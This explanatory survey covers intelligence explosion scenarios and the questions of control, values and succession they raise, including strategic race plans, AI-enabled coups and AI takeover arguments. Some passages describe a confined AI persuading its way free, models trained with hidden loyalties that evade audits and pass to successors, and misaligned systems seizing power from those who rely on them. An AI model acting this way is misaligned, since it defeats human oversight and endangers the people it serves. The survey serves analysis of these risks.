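# Intelligence explosion scenarios and what they assume about control, values and succession

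## What an intelligence explosion is and what its scenarios assume

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing AI research themselves. Advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. The usual end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about what would follow. Some expect people to direct the outcome and use it to build a new order. Others expect AI to seize power, or expect humans to lose influence gradually without any seizure of power. A few would welcome AI as humanity's heir. Sceptics doubt that change will be so abrupt and expect existing institutions to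 set its pace.

### Good's argument and Vinge's reply

The name comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make.

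Good attached a condition to that last step: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat pointed out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most later writers leave this condition out. Good assumed that people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would need grounds for trusting its instructions before they had any independent way to check them.

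Good nonetheless wanted the machine built soon. The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat found, among Good's papers, a 1998 biographical note written in the third person, in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Good was first hopeful and later fearful on the basis of the same argument, because he had changed his mind about whether people could control the machines.

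Good called the explosion unquestionable. The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into premises that critics can deny separately. The first premise in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that people or machines will soon extend it into AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse will soon follow. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or active prevention.

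An explosion depends on the last premise, which can fail in several ways. Returns may diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent. If that pattern continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above its starting point. The self-improving capacity may also be narrow, so that programming skill improves greatly while skill at politics or warfare stays the same. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, since humans or the AI systems themselves might decline to build the next generation. Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that superintelligence will exist, not who would direct it. When Chalmers quoted Good's passage, he stopped just before the condition about docility.

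Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did quote Good's condition, but rejected it. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He gave the outer limits as 2005 and 2030, while Good had thought the machine more likely than not before 2000.

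Vinge gave two reasons, both in response to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining such machines or binding them with rules. He argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the dangerous models. The prison analogy assumes that the machine wants to get out, which is the point in dispute. The argument about rules has kept its force because it depends only on how people behave when they compete.

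Vinge thought the human era could end without humans dying out. He counted physical extinction as one possibility and thought some others might be worse. In the best outcome in the essay, humans enhance themselves and so become their own successors. But he thought that a mind that kept growing for thousands of years might have little fellow feeling with the person it had once been.

### How the loop works

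At an AI company, researchers think of ways to improve a model, write the code, run experiments on expensive chips and interpret the results. If AI systems become able to do this work, each better model would also be a better researcher. The company could make as many copies of it as its chips allow, whereas a human scientist takes decades to raise and train. The larger workforce would find further improvements, which would go into the next model, and that model would then join the workforce too.

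In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) roughly estimate how fast this workforce could grow. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. These trends multiply, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. At those rates, AI labour equal to 1 percent of human research effort would equal about a quarter of it a year later, and nearly six times as much the year after that. People living through this growth might therefore notice little until shortly before AI research effort exceeded their own.

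MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their claim is about technology in general, and they expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments are slow. Their 25-fold figure extrapolates trends that human researchers produced, so it does not presuppose a closed loop. Discoveries tend to get harder to make, so whether full automation leads to an explosion depends on whether growth in research labour outruns those diminishing returns.

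AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The figures come from *When AI builds itself*, a post by Anthropic's own institute that defines recursive self-improvement as a system's fully autonomous design and development of its own successor. Anthropic added that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Writing code is a smaller task than deciding what to build and judging whether it worked. Investors are still funding attempts to automate the whole process. The Information reported that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up with this aim, had raised $650 million.

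### Control, values and succession

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Many later writers have framed the matter the same way, but the word "controlled" leaves open who would control the explosion, whose values the result would serve, and whether humanity would still run its own civilisation. Anyone who describes a future after an intelligence explosion takes a position on all three questions, often without stating it.

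Control here means the ability of humans to set, check and reverse what AI systems do. It differs from alignment, which is how closely an AI system's aims match the intentions of the people it answers to. A well-aligned system might do everything its owners want even though they could no longer stop it. Owners might also keep firm control of a badly aligned system by watching it closely. A takeover occurs when control fails altogether and AI systems gain decisive power over humans against their will.

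It matters which humans have control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of goals, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements through which they used to get what they wanted.

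Control does not guarantee human relevance either, meaning that people still matter to outcomes as workers, as citizens or as those whose choices shape the future. In 1951, Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and remarked that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

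One question about values is whether an AI system's aims stay fixed as each generation builds the next. Chalmers thought it natural that they would, because a system that values scientific progress will want successors that value it too. The values people give to early systems may therefore shape the last ones. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, described the process as a family line in which each AI makes a better child, and then asked what counts as "better". People may make refining that definition part of each generation's job, in which case descendants a few generations later could differ greatly from their ancestors. Chalmers's expectation holds only for aims that the systems do not revise and that are clear enough to pass on intact.

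The other is whether human values keep shaping civilisation as a whole. They might do so even if some AI systems went astray, or stop even if every system kept its aims perfectly. Value preservation is the survival of a set of values through the transition, whether in AI systems or in civilisation at large. Value drift is change in values over time that nobody chose. Value lock-in is the opposite hazard, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time and their mistakes persist with them.

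Succession means that AI replaces humanity as the main bearer of civilisation. It could happen by force, by consent, or gradually, as people hand over one function after another without deciding to be replaced. Whether anything valuable would be lost depends on what one considers valuable. Chalmers distinguished how good an outcome is for particular people and those they care about from how good it is when judged neutrally. Replacing all humans would plausibly be bad in the personal sense. Chalmers allowed that there is a case for calling it good in the neutral sense, at least for someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity. Someone who ties that value to happiness or human relationships has no reason to accept this argument.

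The answers to these questions vary independently. Suppose a general controls the only superintelligence and it obeys every order. A human is in control, the AI's aims never change and no machine has succeeded anyone, but everyone else has lost control and their values have no influence. Now suppose citizens everywhere vote freely, over several generations, to hand their institutions to AI systems, and the last humans die content. Nobody used force, but if the successors feel nothing and care about none of the things those citizens loved, the handover has still lost what mattered to the people who agreed to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on alignment. They list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence, which would include the general's case, as a danger separate from takeover by AI.

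### The taxonomy of three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, September 2025) is the most explicit attempt to sort expert opinion. It collects statements by researchers, executives and policy writers and groups them under three headings. Amadori and his co-author Andrea Miotti work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the paper ends with a call for international coordination to limit the risks.

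Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. They reason that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, and the leader can turn it into military superiority. They must also assume that the operators can keep the system under their control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this, including the speed, but deny that the operators can keep control. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong aims would outmanoeuvre any attempt to restrain it and, in pursuing those aims, would eventually take the resources that people need to live.

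The replacement doctrine has a misleading name, since it expects AI to replace human labour, not humanity. Its adherents think AI will take over some or most of the tasks people now do, but that states, markets and the basic structure of the economy will survive, with humans taking part at least as owners of capital and consumers. Most also expect slower progress. They range from optimists who foresee abundance to pessimists who fear mass unemployment and the erosion of democracy.

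Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts' views fall under more than one heading. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under all three. Under dominance, they cite Amodei for the idea that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Under extinction, they list Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. They also treat one of Amodei's essays as an expression of the replacement doctrine. A person can consistently hold that all three outcomes are possible, with different probabilities, so the headings work better for classifying predictions than for classifying people.

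The scheme classifies people by how far they think AI will transform the world and, if they expect an extreme transformation, whether they think anyone can control the result. It has no category for people who regard succession as desirable. Amadori and colleagues include a line from the scenario *AI 2027* among the forecasts of disaster: "Earth-born civilization has a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us." An advocate of succession could read the first half as good news.

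The scheme also includes gradual loss of control in the extinction doctrine. Amadori and colleagues justify this by arguing that permanent disempowerment is as grave and irrevocable as extinction. They may be right about the stakes, but the causes differ. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction depends on a failure to align a superintelligence. Even if each AI system did what its owner asked, humans could gradually lose their influence as economies, states and cultures stopped depending on them, so better alignment alone would not prevent that loss.

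If we count the gradual loss of influence and the welcome succession as separate views, there are five. Their answers to the questions about control, values and succession are as follows.

| View | Who has control? | What happens to values? | Does AI succeed humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans direct a new order | A company, a state or a coalition keeps it | AI systems keep the aims their controllers set, and those controllers' values prevail | No |
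| AI takes over | No human group keeps it | AI systems pursue aims that conflict with human ones | Yes, by force, with the loss of nearly everything people value |
| Humans lose relevance without a takeover | People lose it step by step, even if each system obeys its owner | Human values gradually stop shaping economies, states and cultures | Yes, by drift, and nobody chooses the loss |
| AI is a worthy successor | Humans need not keep it for ever | What matters lives on in AI, or AI develops something better | Yes, ideally by consent, with gains that outweigh the loss |
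| Institutions set the pace | Existing institutions keep it, because change is slow enough to correct | Human values keep working through law, politics and markets | No, AI remains a technology that people use |

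## A new order directed by humans

People could remain in charge after an intelligence explosion if a group of them leads when AI research is automated, keeps control of what it builds and uses its position decently. This hope takes two forms. In the strategic form, one state or alliance wins a race and sets terms for everyone else. In the abundance form, AI produces gains in medicine, wealth and knowledge that are so large and widely shared that most people have good reason to accept the new order. The two forms differ on how many people would direct that order.

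### How a small lead could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strategic case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. His case rests on four premises, all of which must hold for the good outcome to follow: a small lead in automated research grows, the leader can turn that lead into military and economic superiority, the leader's AI systems obey, and the leader uses its position well.

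In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated how much research labour a leading company would have once AI could do its researchers' jobs. He assumed tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027, which at 2024 prices would generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) an hour. If a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, that is equivalent to about 200 million people working day and night. With half the chips reserved for experiments, the equivalent of 100 million researchers would remain, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory. Aschenbrenner argued that they would speed up progress in algorithms about tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. He expected the speedup to be smaller than the increase in researchers because they would still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

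A tenfold acceleration would make a short lead much more valuable. Suppose two countries are six months apart and both go through the same explosion. Before it starts, the follower is behind by six months of progress at the ordinary pace. Six months after the leader accelerates, the follower is still six months behind on the calendar, but that gap now equals five years of progress at the ordinary pace. The follower can still catch up if the leader's progress levels off, so to keep its advantage the leader must either do something irreversible while the gap is wide or keep accelerating. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only months could be decisive in a fast explosion.

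Theft could wipe out such a lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the key algorithms, or the trained model itself, from American laboratories. With a copy of the automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and perhaps take fewer precautions. He thought the laboratories' security was so poor that this was likely unless they improved it.

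Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a research lead would become a military one. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. But the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He reasoned that superintelligent engineers could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could produce an equally lopsided war.

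The coalition, however, had already built its weapons and trained its troops to use them. An army can't benefit from a superior design until factories have produced it in quantity. Aschenbrenner expected robots to shorten this delay by building factories that would make more robots, and he thought superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces even sooner. He also cited Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, but that victory is weak evidence for what technology and cunning can do alone, because Cortés had many thousands of Indigenous allies and smallpox devastated his opponents.

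A country with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them rather than submit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries in many ways but cannot remove their nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also remove that deterrent, and can then decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly fully amounts to the decisive strategic advantage that adherents of the dominance doctrine expect.

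To gain that monopoly, a state would have to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or intercept their missiles. Aschenbrenner thought AI would probably make this possible through better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and mass-produced interceptors. Hendrycks and his co-authors, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, list similar weapons as possibilities. No one has demonstrated them at the required scale. An attacker would also need great confidence in them, since even a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities.

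### A world with one decision-maker

A state with a strategic monopoly could establish a singleton. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial division.

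A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom also allowed that a moral code could be one, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that everyone else had reason to adopt it. A singleton can therefore contain many independent groups with different aims, much as a liberal democracy does.

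Bostrom thought the main attraction of a singleton was its ability to solve global coordination problems. Rival states may all prefer to avoid an arms race, yet each has reason to continue if it cannot trust the others to stop. A singleton could stop them all. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or keep a small group from using a technological breakthrough to take most of the world's resources.

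The corresponding danger is that a bad singleton has no competitors. When one country adopts a ruinous system today, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give reformers an example to follow, but none of this can happen when a single authority governs everyone. Bostrom also warned against trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, and that it might be permanently stable.

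### What the winner would have to do

A strategic monopoly is of no use to a government whose AI systems disobey it. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would give a country time to work on this problem, which he did not claim anyone had solved. With a two-year lead, the country could delay the next step by six months or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe, but a two-month lead would be too short for either.

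This plan relies on a government's lead both to allow time for safety work and to gain power, but each month spent on safety shrinks that lead. A government that races because it believes a few months will decide everything has a strong reason not to spend those months on safety, which weakens the plan for running the race safely.

Hendrycks and colleagues are far less hopeful that AI would obey people. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI research run autonomously at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. They compare the risk with that of the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Officials who see defeat by a rival as intolerable might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI.

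The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the race on similar grounds. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called the idea of an alliance racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level) fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Being first confers no advantage if no competitor can control the system it builds. The strategic case for racing therefore needs grounds for thinking that the preferred winner could keep control, as well as doubts about a rival's intentions.

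In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner's plan for using a victory in the race to superintelligence starts with the American government taking charge. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. The United States would form a close alliance with other democracies, modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and the alliance would promise not to attack them with it. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

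Aschenbrenner would offer these terms to China once it was clear that the United States would win, but that is when China would have the strongest reason to attack. He expected rivals to be strongly tempted to disable one another's computing clusters before someone pulled irreversibly ahead. Later, the promise of non-interference would depend on the winner's restraint, since no one else could enforce it. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, can prevent challenges to its supremacy and control how its domain is run. The winner would already have the first power and could acquire the second whenever it chose.

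Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that events would get that far. A state's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have reason to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and quiet tampering with training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. A national project in a desert compound would be easy to see from space. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

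*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each power would refrain from seeking a monopoly because it would expect the others to sabotage the attempt. The stalemate would postpone superintelligence and give states time to develop inspections. People would still direct this order, but several powers would share control of it.

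The stalemate might not hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes a race, argues that projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Rivals would also have to notice a bid for dominance in time. That could be hard, because the explosion Aschenbrenner describes lasts a year or less and consists largely of better algorithms, which a company could develop in its existing data centres.

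*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, another reply to Aschenbrenner, disputes the idea that AI is a single prize. It argues that governments will fight to monopolise AI if it works like one all-purpose oracle and army, but that AI may be more like a general supply of intelligence that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge. In that case, a government could protect its military secrets without controlling the whole industry, and the benefits could spread before anyone had won a race.

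### Abundance and its price

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known description of what people would gain. Amodei suggested that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, and that economies might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. Most of the essay is about curing disease, improving mental health and reducing poverty, but its section on peace also contains a strategic plan that he called an "entente".

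Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in AI by securing its own chip supply and restricting that of its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Eventually even its adversaries might find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei wrote that, optimistically, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies have the upper hand. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and many in the West believed then that liberal democracy had no serious rival left.

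The plan is more likely than conquest to win consent, because countries would have something to gain by joining. But the coalition would still be backing its offer with military superiority. The comparison with 1991 would be deserved only if the coalition's members also remained democracies while holding power that no outsider could check.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a less dramatic transition, in which change comes bit by bit and would probably feel manageable to those living through it. He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he described as getting AI systems to act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country" (quoted in TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*).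 Society would set broad limits on its use, and individuals would have great freedom within them. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was thinking about what would come after superintelligence.

Altman's route requires those who control the most powerful systems to share them, but it does not require one country to defeat the others. Cheap access alone would not be enough, because a subscriber can use a model only within the limits its owner sets, and the owner or a government can withdraw access. The owner may also have a stronger model that no customer can use. Billions of people could therefore benefit from superintelligence while a few decided what it would do.

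Amodei returned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published on 26 January and previewed that day in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A developer could run millions of copies of one model, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in about 2027, and to consider what should worry a national security adviser.

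Amodei named five risks. The new country might have hostile goals of its own. If it followed instructions, terrorists might use some of its geniuses to cause mass destruction. A dictator or a company might use all of them to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses might cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth. Rapid change might also destabilise societies in unforeseen ways. Amodei thought people had good odds of overcoming these risks if they acted decisively and carefully. He rejected the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power, though he considered misalignment a real danger.

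He accepted much of the strategic argument about the seizure of power, including the idea that the leader might keep extending its advantage. He also doubted that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country of geniuses. A balance between several AI powers would not remove the danger, because each government could still use AI to repress its own population.

Amodei ranked the possible culprits by how much they worried him. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and extensive surveillance. Democracies that are competitive in AI came second, followed by other non-democratic countries with large data centres. He put AI companies fourth, and acknowledged that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

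His remedy still begins with a democratic lead. Amodei would refuse to sell chips and chip-making tools to China, which he judged to be several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully, as in Aschenbrenner's plan. But Amodei would also limit how democracies use AI. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, perhaps under the supervision of branches of government other than the executive. He feared that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

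These limits address a weakness in the hope for an eternal 1991. In 2024, Amodei presented a lasting democratic advantage as the goal, but in 2026 he placed democratic governments second among the actors that might abuse AI. He still wanted to arm them, and compared them to an immune system that protects the body but can also attack it. A democracy racing against China would have to accept limits on some of its most useful tools just when its leaders could most easily call those limits dangerous.

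A small group might also gain power without using force. Amodei noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2 percent of American output in the Gilded Age. A similar share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. AI could produce personal fortunes well into the trillions, in Amodei's view. People with that much money could heavily influence government policy while elections continued as before.

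### When humans in control means very few humans

Aschenbrenner worried that if AI systems replaced most of a laboratory's staff, its chief executive might be able to overthrow the American government without any employee's help. He concluded that the government should control superintelligence, because its courts, laws and customs, such as generals refusing illegal orders, had restrained power for centuries.

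But Aschenbrenner also predicted that a dictator could have a robotic army programmed for perfect obedience and would no longer need to fear coups or popular uprisings. An elected president could command the same kind of army. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove one of the restraints that made government control seem safer, unless someone designs the machines to refuse illegal orders. Even the hopeful ending of the scenario *AI 2027* leaves a small committee in charge.

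*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this danger. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, and a plot fails if enough of them do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use it for a coup, even in an established democracy.

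One way AI could concentrate power is by replacing people who might refuse orders. As an army or ministry adopts AI, it needs fewer soldiers and officials. If the new systems obey only the person at the top, that person can give orders that a human staff would have resisted. No one has to plan this. A government could automate to save money and time, and a later leader could find that the staff who might have refused were no longer there.

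Hidden loyalties would allow someone outside the chain of command to do the same. A developer could train an AI system to appear to serve its users while secretly favouring one person's interests. If that system then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army might buy the system, test it and find nothing wrong, because the system would reveal its loyalty only when that person needed it.

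Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access. An intelligence explosion could put one project far ahead of the others, and only a few senior people might be able to use its best model. They could use it for hacking, persuasion, weapons development and political strategy before outsiders knew what it could do. Faster progress would widen the gap between the model inside the laboratory and those available to everyone else.

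The mechanisms could reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to build a hidden loyalty into a system, then supply that system to an army that was already replacing its soldiers with AI. The AI would obey the executive throughout. Better methods for making AI obedient would not prevent this, and they might make it easier if there were no rules about whom the AI should obey.

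A plotter who relied on AI might also lose control of it. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily have other people check them. Misaligned systems could exploit this and keep the power for themselves.

This forecast depends on particular conditions. Human soldiers and officials can still resist while they do most of the work. Rival companies with comparable AI might expose or block a plot, and armies may automate too slowly for an executive to exploit a brief lead. The case is strongest if one project has pulled far ahead and important institutions have already handed much of their work to its systems, which is the position the winner would hold according to the strategic argument.

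### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson and colleagues want the safeguards in place early because the danger arises before anyone attempts a coup. They say AI projects should prohibit using their systems to seize power, enforce that rule, audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

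A ban on AI systems helping with coups is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis. In a disputed election, each side may claim to be the lawful government, and an AI system that must refuse illegal orders would have to decide which side to believe. The people who train the system could also change what it refuses. Outsiders would need enough access to detect such a change and enough authority to stop it.

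Auditing presents a different problem because a hidden loyalty is designed to pass inspection. Auditors might need to examine how a company trained a model as well as how the finished model behaves. They might also rely on AI tools to search so much material, and tools from the company under investigation could share the loyalty the auditors were looking for.

Sharing the best systems would make it harder for a few people to monopolise them, but it would give thieves more targets. Aschenbrenner instead proposes a small research team in a secure location. Buying from several suppliers helps only if their products do not fail in the same way. Amodei, discussing misalignment, pointed out that AI companies use similar training methods and that many systems may descend from a few base models. Related systems could also inherit the same hidden loyalty.

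*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which favours a national effort, proposes mechanisms analogous to the nuclear chain of command so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. In the United States, however, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The procedure is good at preventing unauthorised launches, but it gives no one else a veto over the president. Checking the person at the top would require something different, such as the consent of officials whom that person cannot dismiss.

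### Who decides in 2026

Governments have begun to claim a say over the most capable models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, described how this happened in the United States. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly rejected a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice.

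In this episode, customers lost access to two models for nearly three weeks because of a decision they had no part in, so wide access did not give them control. The government also showed that it could overrule a leading company without merging the laboratories into a national project. That power is a check on company executives, but it strengthens the executive branch, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely plotters. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how officials use their new influence.

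Congress could give this power a firmer legal basis. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reviewed three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than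 Aschenbrenner expects the entire intelligence explosion to last.

Evaluators inside a company come closest to addressing exclusive access, because they could learn about a powerful model while only a few people were using it. A rule about release would not by itself reveal a model that a company kept for its own use. But to protect the public from a president who wanted to misuse the technology, evaluators who report to the executive branch would also have to report to Congress, the courts or another body the president does not control.

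Andy Burnham has called for countries to ensure that humans always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the two leading AI powers. A general promise of human oversight would still allow a government to put a few of its own officials in charge. Independent checks could prevent that if the inspectors had authority over governments as well as companies.

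## The end of human control through AI takeover

Every plan for a human-directed order, from Aschenbrenner's alliance to the Manchester Compact, needs AI systems that do what somebody tells them. Writers who expect an AI takeover think nobody will know how to build such systems by the time superintelligence arrives. If they are right, it matters little who builds it first, as Tegmark argued when he opposed the race.

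Two books argue at length that AI could take over. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats takeover as a serious danger that people should prepare for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says it will happen unless governments stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the argument, reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

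The argument has five steps, and the speed of an intelligence explosion matters much more to some of them than to others.

### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human ethics better than any philosopher, and use that understanding to predict what people will do, without changing its goal.

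Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are "two very different things" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia).

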